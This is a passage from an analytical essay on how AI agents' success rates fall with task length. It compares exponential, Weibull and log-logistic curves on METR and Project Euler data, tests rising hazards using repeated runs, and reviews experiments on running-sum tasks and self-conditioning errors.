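A small risk of failure that doesn't depend on task length can produce a low κ. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard with a half-life of 12 hours, but also fails 2% of tasks of every length because it misreads the instructions or a tool doesn't start. A Weibull curve through its T50 and its success rate on one-minute tasks has a κ of 0.53, while a curve through its T50 and its success rate on one-hour tasks has a κ of 0.89. Neither value would be a reason to think that the agent's hazard falls between its third hour and its sixth, although one could call the hazard falling overall because part of the risk comes at the very start.

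Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. If METR records a 30-minute task as taking two hours, an agent's easy success is counted among the long tasks, while failures on tasks recorded as too short are counted among the short ones. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of METR's expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be too long, because the extremes of noisy measurements tend to be exaggerated.

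Averaging an exponential curve over errors of this size gives a ratio of T80 to T50 between 0.24 and 0.28, depending on whether the task lengths come from estimates or single timings. A Weibull curve with a ratio in that range has a κ between 0.80 and 0.88. Timing errors alone could therefore explain the upper part of Hamilton's range, but not values near 0.6.

Barry also tried to remove the noise from the real data with SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). He added more random error to the human times, tracked how the horizons changed, and extrapolated the trend back to zero error. For Opus 4.6, he combined this with a version of METR's curve that allows a 0.5% failure rate on even the easiest tasks. The last column below converts each ratio into the κ of a Weibull curve with the same T80 and T50.

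| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | T50 | T80 | T80/T50 | Equivalent κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h | over 2 h | over 0.22 | over 0.75 |
| Corrected for timing errors | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Corrected, with a 0.5% failure allowance | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| The same, on METR's private tasks only | 5 h 9 min | 1 h 11 min | 0.23 | 0.77 |
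| Constant hazard | | | 0.32 | 1 |

Each adjustment brings Opus 4.6 closer to a constant hazard, but none reaches it. Barry warns against relying on the corrected figures. When he added about as much noise as the data probably already contain, T50 sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. The 0.5% allowance was a rough guess based on research on human reliability, so a larger one might be just as reasonable.

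Easy-task failures and timing errors can produce a κ below 1 by themselves. They probably explain much of why κ is low for the strongest agents, though whether they explain all of it remains open. Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length also flatten the curve, so Zhao objects that no pooled curve can show how the hazard changes within a task.

### A test on mathematics problems

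METR's suite consists mostly of software work, but Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested the exponential on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each puzzle has a single number as its answer, which people usually find by combining mathematics with a computer program. The site records how soon after publication each registered user submits the right answer. Holmes and Schmitt used 3,840 attempts at 50 recent problems by 26 configurations, each consisting of a language model with a particular effort setting and, in some cases, a program that organised its attempts. They measured each problem's length as the geometric mean of the five fastest human times, because slower users may have started late.

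For each configuration, they sorted the problems by human time, divided them into six equal-sized groups, and calculated the average success rate in each group. Under a constant hazard, the success rate is 100% at zero human time, and its logarithm falls in a straight line as human time increases. They fitted such a line, with the half-life as its only adjustable parameter, to the 22 configurations with enough problems.

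The median R² was 0.92, where 1 means that every group lies exactly on the line. GPT-5.4, which attempted all 50 problems, reached 0.994 with a half-life of 4.07 hours. Its T50 on METR's two-parameter curve was 4.28 hours. The fit was worst for GPT-5.1 (0.47) and GPT-5 (0.65), and Holmes and Schmitt cannot explain why these two differ so much from their successors. When they no longer forced the line to start at 100%, it still started between 85% and 115% for 18 of the 22 configurations.

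These are good fits for a one-parameter curve, but the method makes them look better. A line through only six points can easily get a high R², and GPT-5.4's R² dropped to between 0.85 and 0.89 with seven or eight groups. Holmes and Schmitt also had to leave out any group in which a model solved nothing, because zero has no logarithm. Success fell furthest in those groups, so leaving them out could hide a drop faster than exponential.

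Their log-logistic fits, which use every problem, including those that no attempt solved, suggest that this may have happened. In 18 of the 19 configurations for which they list both horizons, T80 is more than 0.32 times T50. The median ratio is about 0.49, which corresponds to a κ of about 1.6. Most agents' success therefore falls more steeply on Project Euler than a constant hazard predicts, whereas on METR's suite it falls less steeply. GPT-5.4's ratio is 0.32, so its success curve is almost exactly exponential.

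The shape also depends on whose times define the length of a problem. When only the fastest solver's time is used, GPT-5.4's T80 is 0.31 of its T50. When the 50 fastest solvers' times are used, the ratio drops to 0.16 and the equivalent κ to about 0.6, although the agent's answers are the same. The same change raises Claude Opus 4.6's ratio from 0.31 to 0.39. Because κ depends on how people were timed as well as on the agent, applying a value from one benchmark to another would be risky.

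Even a close fit would not establish Ord's mechanism. Ord explains the exponential by treating a task as a long series of subtasks, where failing any one ends the attempt. But solving a Project Euler problem often depends on finding one mathematical shortcut, after which little can go wrong. Holmes and Schmitt make this point and regard the result as encouraging but not decisive.

### A 12-hour horizon under three curves

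Suppose an agent has a T50 of 12 hours, close to METR's figure for Opus 4.6. The Weibull curve below uses κ = 0.6, the value Ord gives as typical of agents, and the log-logistic uses a slope of 0.8, close to the shared slope in METR's comparison. T99 is 720 minutes times 0.0145 for the exponential, 0.0145^(1/0.6) for the Weibull, and (1/99)^(1/0.8) for the log-logistic.

| | Exponential | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 |
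|---|---|---|---|
| T99 | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| T80 | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 7 min |
| Success at 1 hour | 94% | 86% | 88% |
| Success at 6 hours | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| Success at 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success at 24 hours | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Success at 48 hours | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| Success at 120 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 14% |

Between one hour and 24 hours, the Weibull and log-logistic curves are never more than about two percentage points apart. No benchmark of METR's size could distinguish them in that range, which is why Hamilton's comparison favored neither. The exponential is only slightly easier to distinguish. Telling a 71% success rate from a 63% one at six hours would take about 140 independent tasks of roughly that length, and METR has 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

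The curves diverge outside this range. The agent would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to ten minutes under the exponential, but only up to half a minute under the Weibull. On three-week projects of 120 working hours, it would almost never succeed under the exponential but would succeed one time in seven under the log-logistic. That success rate might be well worth paying for if checking the results was cheap.

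The slope matters as much as the choice of formula. Zhao's fit for Opus 4.6 has a slope of about 0.61 instead of 0.8. With a T50 of 12 hours, the lower slope reduces the log-logistic T99 from 2.3 minutes to 22 seconds, which is below the Weibull T99. It also raises success at 48 hours from 25% to 30%. Using Hamilton's fits, Ord put the Weibull T99 at one-twentieth of the log-logistic T99, compared with about a quarter in the table. He slightly favoured the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance, but accepted that the data didn't settle the question.

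Even T80 is uncertain. METR (2026) points out in its January note on limitations that improving on the long tasks an agent usually fails can lower its T80, because the two ends of METR's curve can't move separately. Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) refits the data with a model that lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. In that model, T80 for a task of typical difficulty differs by about a factor of ten from T80 averaged over all tasks.

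On short tasks, better curves won't solve the problem, because the three predictions differ by less than the error that faulty tasks are likely to cause. On ten-minute tasks, the agent would fail 1% of the time under the exponential, 3% under the log-logistic and 5% under the Weibull. If 2% of those tasks were broken, an agent with a constant hazard would appear to fail 3% of them, matching the log-logistic prediction. For long tasks, there are no results to fit, because METR has no tasks of 48 or 120 hours.

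When an agent's T50 lies well inside the range of METR's tasks, the middle of its curve is well measured, so most reasonable curves give similar horizons and the success rate at half or twice T50 doesn't depend much on the formula. Opus 4.6's T50 is not well inside that range. It drops from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when only METR's private tasks are counted, mainly because this excludes a few public machine-learning tasks on which the model did extremely well. As agents improve, the middle of their curves moves into the part of the suite with the fewest tasks and the least reliable human times.

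## What repeated attempts at the same task add

One four-hour task may consist of routine edits to many files, while another may require finding a bug that no error message points to. Averaging over tasks that differ in this way can make the hazard appear to fall even if it is constant on each task. Running an agent several times on the same task helps reveal these differences, because the runs tend to have the same outcome when the task is clearly within the agent's ability or clearly beyond it.

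### How easy tasks flatten a curve

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task. Half of the tasks are hard for it, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Its average success rate on tasks of t hours is then ½ × 2^(−t) + ½ × 2^(−t/16), which gives a T50 of about 3 hours.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average | Single half-life of 3 hours |
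|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% | 79% |
| 3 hours | 13% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 16% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 50% | 25% | 2.5% |

At 16 hours the agent succeeds ten times as often as it would with a single half-life of 3 hours. Treating the average as the survival curve of one kind of task would suggest that the hazard falls from 0.37 per hour at the start to 0.12 after three hours and 0.04 after 16. A Weibull curve with the same T50 and T80 has a κ of 0.75, in the middle of the range Hamilton found for leading models. But the hazard does not fall during any individual task in the example. Hard tasks account for a third of the successes at one hour and almost none at eight, so the right-hand end of the curve describes only the easy ones.

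James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard worked this out for human mortality in 1979, and called the hidden differences between people frailty. Frail people tend to die early, so those who reach a very old age tend to be robust. The population's death rate therefore rises more slowly with age than any one person's risk of dying.

As Zhao points out, Ord noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper that averaging exponential curves with different rates would make the combined hazard appear to fall. This caveat also applies to the κ values that later led him to give up the constant hazard.

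### How much equally long tasks differ

Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each of METR's tasks from the record of which agents solved it. Human time predicts difficulty well except between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task's difficulty has little to do with its length. In other fields, the link can be weak at all task lengths. They cite METR's finding of a low correlation on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of paid work. In such a field, a success curve plotted against human time would be nearly flat whether or not the hazard changed during a run.

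In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss used item-response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, using only the record of who answered which questions correctly. Moss treated agents as students and tasks as questions, and found that many tasks were as hard as the average task several times longer.

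T80 can therefore mean either the length at which an agent solves a task of typical difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts averaged over all tasks, easy and hard. The two lengths are equal for T50 in Moss's model because easy and hard tasks balance. They don't balance at 80%, because an unusually easy task can raise the success rate by at most 20 percentage points, while an unusually hard one can lower it by up to 80.

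Moss estimates that T80 is roughly ten times longer for a typical task than for the average over tasks, and the difference is larger for some agents. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimates a T80 of 21 minutes for a typical task and 48 seconds for the average, while METR's figure is 15 minutes. He first concluded that METR's horizons describe typical tasks and therefore overstate T80 about tenfold. Commenters familiar with METR's method replied that METR fits its curve to all runs on all tasks near a given length, so differences in difficulty already make the curve flatter. Moss accepted that he had been wrong about what METR computes.

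Moss's average T80 may also be too low. A statistician who does some work with METR had built a similar model, also averaging over tasks, and got T80 values about twice METR's for recent leading models. The statistician suspected that the two models disagreed because of tasks whose human times are estimates. Moss's model treats an error in an estimate as a real difference in difficulty, and the estimates are poor. The statistician recalled that where METR had both an estimate and a measured time for a task, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three. The tenfold gap is therefore partly due to errors in the recorded human times.

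The average is the relevant figure for someone who gives an agent whatever work comes in. Someone who could recognise the hard tasks in advance and keep them back would get much better results than the average. Agents are not yet much help in identifying those tasks. According to Princeton's *Key Findings*, the web summary of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), recent models' stated confidence matches their overall accuracy better than it used to, but their ability to distinguish tasks they will solve from those they won't has stagnated.

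### What a second run reveals

An agent that succeeds half the time on three-hour tasks might have a 50% chance on each task, in which case two independent runs at the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. It might instead always solve half of the tasks and never solve the others, in which case both runs would succeed 50% of the time. The agent with half-lives of 1 and 16 hours falls between these extremes, at 39%. Distinguishing these cases requires at least two runs per task.

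In METR's data, repeated runs by one agent at the same task have the same outcome far more often than they would if tasks of equal length were equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% of the sets of runs would then be all passes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. GPT-5's results show the same pattern on tasks near its T50, where it always solved a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each run at the mixed tasks, two runs would both succeed on about 42% of the tasks in this range.

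Repeated runs agree less on some other benchmarks. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts but in all of eight attempts only about 25% of the time. That second figure would have been 2% if every task had been equally hard, and 61% if the model had always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the rest. So the tasks differed considerably in difficulty, and chance also affected whether the model succeeded at a given task. Researchers at Princeton likewise found that all the models they tested had a substantial gap between being able to solve a task and solving it every time.

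The rate at which two runs both succeed also gives evidence about the hazard. If an agent has a constant hazard λ on a task of t minutes, one run succeeds with probability e^(−λt), and two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt). This is also the probability that one run completes a task twice as long with the same hazard. The equality holds for every value of λ, so it also holds when hard and easy tasks are averaged. In the example, two runs both succeed on 39% of three-hour tasks, the same rate at which one run succeeds on six-hour tasks. If the hazard is constant within each task, the curve for two successes lies one doubling of task length to the left of the curve for one, however much tasks differ.

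The distance between the two curves changes if the hazard rises or falls during a task. Suppose the risk accumulated by time t within a single task grows as t^k, where k is the shape parameter of a Weibull curve. Requiring a second success doubles the accumulated risk, as does making the task 2^(1/k) times as long, so the curves are 1/k doublings of task length apart. If the hazard rises, k is greater than 1 and the distance is less than one doubling, because the later part of a task contains more risk than the earlier part.

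The table below applies this to an agent with a T50 of 12 hours and a log-logistic slope of 0.8. Every row uses the same single-run success curve.

| Within-task shape k | Hazard during a task | Distance in doublings | Two successes at 12 hours | Length at which both runs succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falling | 1.25 | 33% | 5 h 3 min |
| 1 | Constant | 1 | 36% | 6 h |
| 2 | Rising | 0.5 | 43% | 8 h 29 min |
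| 4 | Rising steeply | 0.25 | 47% | 10 h 5 min |

The differences in the fourth column are only a few percentage points, so a suite with a few dozen tasks near an agent's T50 can measure k only roughly.

### Zhao's test

Zhao derived this relation in November 2026 and applied it to METR's data. If the hazards of different tasks differ only by a constant multiple, these differences can flatten the pooled curve but never steepen it. The curve within a task must therefore be at least as steep as the pooled curve. A pooled κ of 0.6 is compatible with any within-task k of 0.6 or more, which includes falling, constant and rising hazards. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed widely in difficulty, the fitted κ was 0.53, which is lower than the value Ord gives as typical of agents.

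A pooled curve is more informative when it is steep. If its log-logistic slope is above 1, which happens when T80 is more than a quarter of T50, no mixture of constant or falling hazards can produce it. By this reasoning, most of the agents that Holmes and Schmitt tested on Project Euler would have a rising hazard, though that result depended on whose solving times defined a problem's length.

For slopes below 1, Zhao used repeated runs. The method fits a log-logistic curve to the one-run success rates, then shifts it left until it matches the rate at which pairs of runs both succeed. The size of the shift, measured in doublings of task length, estimates 1/k. A shift of less than one doubling points to a rising hazard, and a shift of more than one points to a falling hazard. This inference doesn't require the hazard to follow a Weibull curve. If the average hazard from the start of a task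 to a given point never increases as that point moves later, the shift must be at least one doubling.

METR has released records of individual runs for both versions of its suite, with 41,629 runs in the older release and 24,008 in the newer. The two releases share 155 tasks, so the newer one is not an independent replication. Zhao counts a model as leading if its T50 in the reanalysis is at least 100 minutes, which gives five leading models in the older release and ten in the newer.

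The table gives the estimated distances for the four leading models that appear in both releases and for Claude Opus 4.6, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.39 (0.18 to 0.71) | 0.52 (0.29 to 0.85) |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.48) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.76) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.45 (0.21 to 0.80) | 0.36 (0.21 to 0.56) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.04 to 0.57) | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.85) |
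| Claude Opus 4.6 | not included | 0.53 (0.29 to 0.93) |

No AI model in either release had an interval for 1/k entirely above 1, which Zhao calls a failure to detect a falling hazard. The test had little chance of detecting one. Under the statistical model, 1/k can't exceed 1 divided by the slope of the pooled curve. For the leading AI models in the older release, that ceiling was between 0.90 and 1.13. For those in the newer release it was between 0.99 and 1.65, while the intervals were typically more than half a doubling wide.

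The evidence for a rising hazard is stronger, at least in the older release, where all five leading models had intervals entirely below 1. In the newer release, nine of ten did. For GPT-5 in the older release, the estimates imply that two runs both succeed about 45% of the time on tasks as long as its T50, compared with 32% if the distance were one doubling. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures are 44% and 40%, a much smaller difference from which to draw a conclusion.

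Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's *The reliability gap*, a preprint of October 2026, fits the same pattern. According to Zhao, it found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is shorter than T50 by a factor of 2.33 in the older release and 2.39 in the newer one, averaged over models. A constant hazard within tasks would make the factor 4, whereas the measured factors correspond to a k of about 1.6. Merlet Echavarría treats the result as a measure of reliability and makes no claim about the hazard. Both analyses use METR's runs, so this one is more a check on the calculation than a second piece of evidence.

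### When the human times are measured

The result for the newer release disappears when the analysis uses only tasks that METR timed people doing. None of the ten leading models then has an interval entirely below 1. In the older release, three of the five still have such an interval.

Part of the reason may be that fewer tasks remain. METR relies on an expert's value for 29% of the tasks in the newer suite, including most of the longest. Removing these leaves out most of the tasks on which the best agents begin to fail, and therefore most of the information about where those agents' success curves fall.

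But the estimates changed as well as the intervals. Across all 20 models in the newer release, the median distance was 0.66 with every task and 0.78 with only the timed tasks. It was 0.98 with only the tasks whose times were estimated, though just 13 models had enough data for this. Each group alone was closer to a constant hazard than the two combined, so mixing them may have created part of the effect. Zhao suggests errors in the human times and the changing mix of tasks as possible causes, but doesn't establish either.

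ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in human task times as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error affected all tasks alike, it would move the one-run and two-run curves together and leave the distance between them unchanged. An error in only the estimated times wouldn't cancel, because the share of tasks with estimated times grows with task length.

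Ordinary random error, where recorded times scatter around the true ones, increases the distance and so makes a rising hazard harder to detect. When Zhao used Barry's noise estimates to correct for this, the median distance for leading models fell from 0.52 to 0.43 in the newer release and from 0.39 to 0.34 in the older one. But this correction is too large if the true times instead scatter around the recorded ones, as they may when an expert gives many tasks the same round estimate. The data aren't enough to determine which kind of error METR's times contain.

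### Other reasons for runs to agree

Zhao infers a rising hazard from agreement between runs, so anything else that makes runs agree will bias the test toward that result. Runs launched together may share a faulty server or a slow network, for example. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs that started in different batches. The results still indicated a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older release. In the newer release, only five models had enough such pairs, and the results indicated a rising hazard for three of them.

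A direct comparison found no clear sign that runs in the same batch agreed more than runs in different batches, but it would have missed a modest excess correlation of 0.1 about nine times in ten. The correlation needed to eliminate the result is much larger, at least 0.26 in the newer release and 0.57 in the older. Princeton's data make it less likely that repeated runs are near-copies, because agents on its benchmarks tended to choose the same kinds of action in a different order each time, and their use of text and computing power varied widely.

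The test also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. If a larger share of long tasks were impossible, runs on long tasks would agree for a reason unrelated to the hazard. Zhao checked the model using triples of runs. The model predicts that the curve for all three runs succeeding lies 1.58 times as far from the single-run curve as the curve for pairs does. The estimates from pairs and triples were compatible for all five leading models in the older release and nine of ten in the newer. This is reassuring, but the check wouldn't detect every violation.

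Even a correct estimate of k may not describe what a user experiences. Suppose that each minute of human work has a 0.1% chance of containing an obstacle that a certain agent never gets past, and that the agent never fails otherwise. Its half-life would be about eleven and a half hours, and the chance of meeting the first obstacle would be the same in every minute of a new task, exactly as in Ord's model. But repeated runs on any one task would all stop at the same obstacle, so the test would give a distance of zero and the steepest possible rise in the hazard. That result is correct for each particular task, because the risk is zero until the agent reaches the obstacle and total once it does. But a user who hands over a new task doesn't know where the obstacle is, and so faces a constant hazard.

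The very low distances in the older release seem to reflect obstacles of this kind more than errors that build up gradually. GPT-5's distance of 0.27 corresponds to a k of 3.7. Taken literally, that value means that doubling a task's length would multiply its accumulated risk by 13, so a 90% success rate would fall to 25%. A limit on what the model can do at all seems a more natural explanation for such a steep drop.

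### Whether a long task is a short one continued

The most important assumption, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption, is that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that just goes on for longer. METR never observes one task at two lengths, so its data can't show whether this is true. Without the assumption, k describes how quickly difficulty rises across tasks as human time increases, and contains no information about what happens in the third hour of a run.

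The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found gives reason to doubt the assumption for short tasks. If a 30-minute task were a 2-minute task continued for 28 more minutes, it should be noticeably harder, since an agent would have 15 times as long to go wrong. In METR's suite, it is hardly harder. A 2-minute task there may be an awkward factual question, and a 30-minute task may be ordinary programming. The flat stretch alone doesn't explain the agreement between runs, because when Zhao left out every task shorter than eight minutes, nine of the ten leading models in the newer release and four of the five in the older one still had intervals below 1.

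A k above 1 on longer tasks has two possible explanations. The agent may become more likely to fail as its own mistakes accumulate. Alternatively, difficulty may grow faster than the time people need, because a job that takes people eight hours often requires knowledge or judgment that no one-hour job does. In that case, the agent need not be more likely to fail in the eighth hour of a long task than in the first.

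The work is also a single-author preprint. Zhao reports many intervals without correcting for their number, and discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, with the author checking the proofs and results. The central relation between the one-run and two-run curves takes two lines to derive and is easy to verify. The estimates from METR's data depend on many more choices and need to be replicated by others before they can be treated as settled.

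The objection to inferring a falling hazard from a κ below 1 is more secure, because it doesn't depend on those estimates. Ord's revision may still describe the pooled curve correctly, and that curve is the right one for predicting success on a randomly chosen task of a given length within METR's suite, but it is a poor guide to any particular task. If an agent completes a task 90% of the time, it would complete the same task extended to twice its length 81% of the time with a k of 1, 83% with a k of 0.8, and 66% with a k of 2.

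Pranay Mahendrakar makes a related argument in *Three hazards under one horizon*, an October 2026 preprint that Zhao cites. Mahendrakar holds that constant hazards, steps that become less reliable, and log-logistic curves describe different levels of the same data. On this view, the trend in T50 hardly depends on which account is right, but every forecast about high success rates does. Mahendrakar recommends that benchmark results include the distribution of success rates across tasks, measured by repeated attempts, as well as the average.

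Even that would leave the prefix assumption untested. Zhao proposes nested tasks, where the short version is the opening part of the long one, with repeated runs at each length. Researchers could also deliberately insert errors and see whether the agent recovers, which would help distinguish failures caused by compounding mistakes from failures on tasks that were too hard from the start.

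## Experiments that lengthen the same task

Nested tasks of the kind Zhao proposes are easy to build when the work is simple and repetitive. Adding up 200 numbers starts with adding up the first 100, so the long task is the short one continued. Both tasks require the same skills, so a missing skill can't explain a lower success rate on the long one. A program can also calculate the right answer after every step, which lets researchers compare the error rate at step 5 with the rate at step 100.

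Benchmarks rarely allow such a comparison. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks and measured each task's length by a reference solution, because a failing model may repeat actions until it hits the step limit, which makes a short task look long. Success was lower on longer tasks, but according to the paper, this association doesn't prove that length causes failure. The fatal step in a finished run is also hard to find. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the best method on one collection of failed runs identified it only 14.2% of the time.

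### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. In each turn, the prompt names one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. Since the model is given both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the sequence of words), it can fail only by carrying out the plan incorrectly.

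They tested two families of open models, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion), and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models lasted more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% reliability per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Falling to 50% in 15 turns would require a constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect accuracy on the first turn.

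The first turn, however, is easier than the others because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number and repeat it. When Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately, models stayed close to perfect over long runs of lookup alone and of addition alone. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and only had to keep the total. The main difficulty seems to be keeping the total up to date while also looking up numbers.

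*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) measured the hazard per step on a still simpler task, in which the model adds 1 to a counter. The model succeeded at this task but failed at the running sum. According to the paper, these results are consistent because each turn of the sum requires a lookup and a two-digit addition. An error rate per step is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the step.

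### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues also measured accuracy at each turn. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. This rule doesn't count earlier mistakes against later turns, so accuracy would stay flat if the error rate were constant. Instead, accuracy fell over successive turns.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because the models were reacting to their own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. If accuracy still drops by turn 100 when every past answer is correct, the drop can't be a reaction to mistakes, and any further drop when errors are planted must be due to those errors.

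Both explanations were partly right. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, although larger models lost less. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100. Planted errors reduced accuracy further, and increasing model size did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after a series of wrong answers may be another wrong answer.

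*Pigeonholing* (2026) found a similar effect on other problems. One earlier mistake in the conversation lowered performance by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. More than three-quarters of the wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the conversation.

Self-conditioning lowers average accuracy, but it doesn't raise the hazard, because a run on this task has already failed by the time the model can react to a mistake. The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore the drop in accuracy after 100 turns of correct history. Some of that drop may come from the arithmetic, because the total has typically reached several hundred by then and the additions are longer.

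The three largest models show little sign of a rising hazard over 100 turns, but a small rise would be easy to miss. If the error rate per turn grew from 0.1% to 1%, accuracy would barely change on a chart, but the expected number of turns before the next error would fall from about 1,000 to 100.

Self-conditioning matters more in work where an agent can repair its mistakes. A first error isn't fatal there, but it can make the next one more likely, so the agent has more to repair. Sinha and colleagues looked for this pattern in annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistance), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled it. They got these rough figures by reading notes on failed runs and looking for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, and they caution that it is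 often a matter of opinion whether a step in such tasks is correct.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of producing the most likely continuation of the text. The set-up also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Gemma 3 models told to think step by step still made more errors after a history of errors, so written reasoning alone did not prevent the effect.

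Models without reasoning did better when they could see only the most recent turns. This works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but few real tasks have that property. Telling models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner. Qwen3's reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

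### How far reasoning models got in one turn

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one go. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest batch of words that models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add up more than six. Reasoning models handled hundreds, and GPT-5 handled more than 2,000.

The second column of the table gives the measured lengths. The other two columns are calculated from those lengths assuming a constant hazard, under which a model that completes n steps 80% of the time has an error rate of 1 − 0.8^(1/n) per step.

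| Model (all from 2025) | Steps at 80% success | Implied error rate per step | Implied T50 in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% | about 6,760 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% | about 1,340 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% | about 1,190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% | about 370 |

The per-step success rates of GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet differ by only 0.04 percentage points, but the task lengths they can achieve differ by a factor of five. Both models would have scored close to 100% on a test of single steps.

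The implied rates are approximate because Sinha and colleagues, to save money, used only 20 to 50 runs for each of the leading models. With 50 runs, a measured success rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate between about 67% and 89%, so the error rate could be anywhere from half to nearly double the figure in the table. Testing each model at one length also can't show whether the hazard is constant, so the T50 column is an extrapolation. Because only the final sum counts, a reasoning model can correct a slip before it answers, so the rates cover only errors that remain in the answer.

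In theory, a model could add a list of numbers in parallel instead of one after another, so a longer list might not require more sequential steps. Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices to multiply, which are harder to shortcut, and found the same pattern. Models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but managed substantially longer chains with it.

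### When the decline looks exponential

Testing for a constant hazard requires success rates at several task lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports these rates from 10,664 runs by nine models on four artificial tasks of 2 to 32 steps. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to DeepSeek-V3 and included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Most date from 2024, and all are far weaker than today's leading models.

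For each of the 36 pairs of model and task, Mittal compared three shapes: a constant chance of success per step, a sudden drop at some threshold, and a straight line. He scored them with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The constant chance fit best in 28 pairs. In the other eight, models stayed near perfect up to a critical length, and then their performance dropped sharply.

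This experiment supports the constant-hazard model more directly than the others described here. But the comparison left out the Weibull curve, whose hazard can rise or fall gradually, and each pair had at most five lengths, which leaves little detail to fit.

A constant hazard rate fits the stronger models badly on the most agent-like task. In this task, the agent must follow a hidden chain of nodes to a target, and it can find the next node only by inspecting the current one with a tool. Under a constant hazard, the success rate at 16 steps should be the square of the rate at eight.

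| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Predicted at 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B fell much further than predicted between eight and 16 steps, and GPT-4o mini fell sharply between four and eight. All the reported rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 runs. Even with so few runs, chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop from 87% to 13%, but the data are noisy. Two weaker models did better at 16 steps than at eight, although a true survival curve can never rise.

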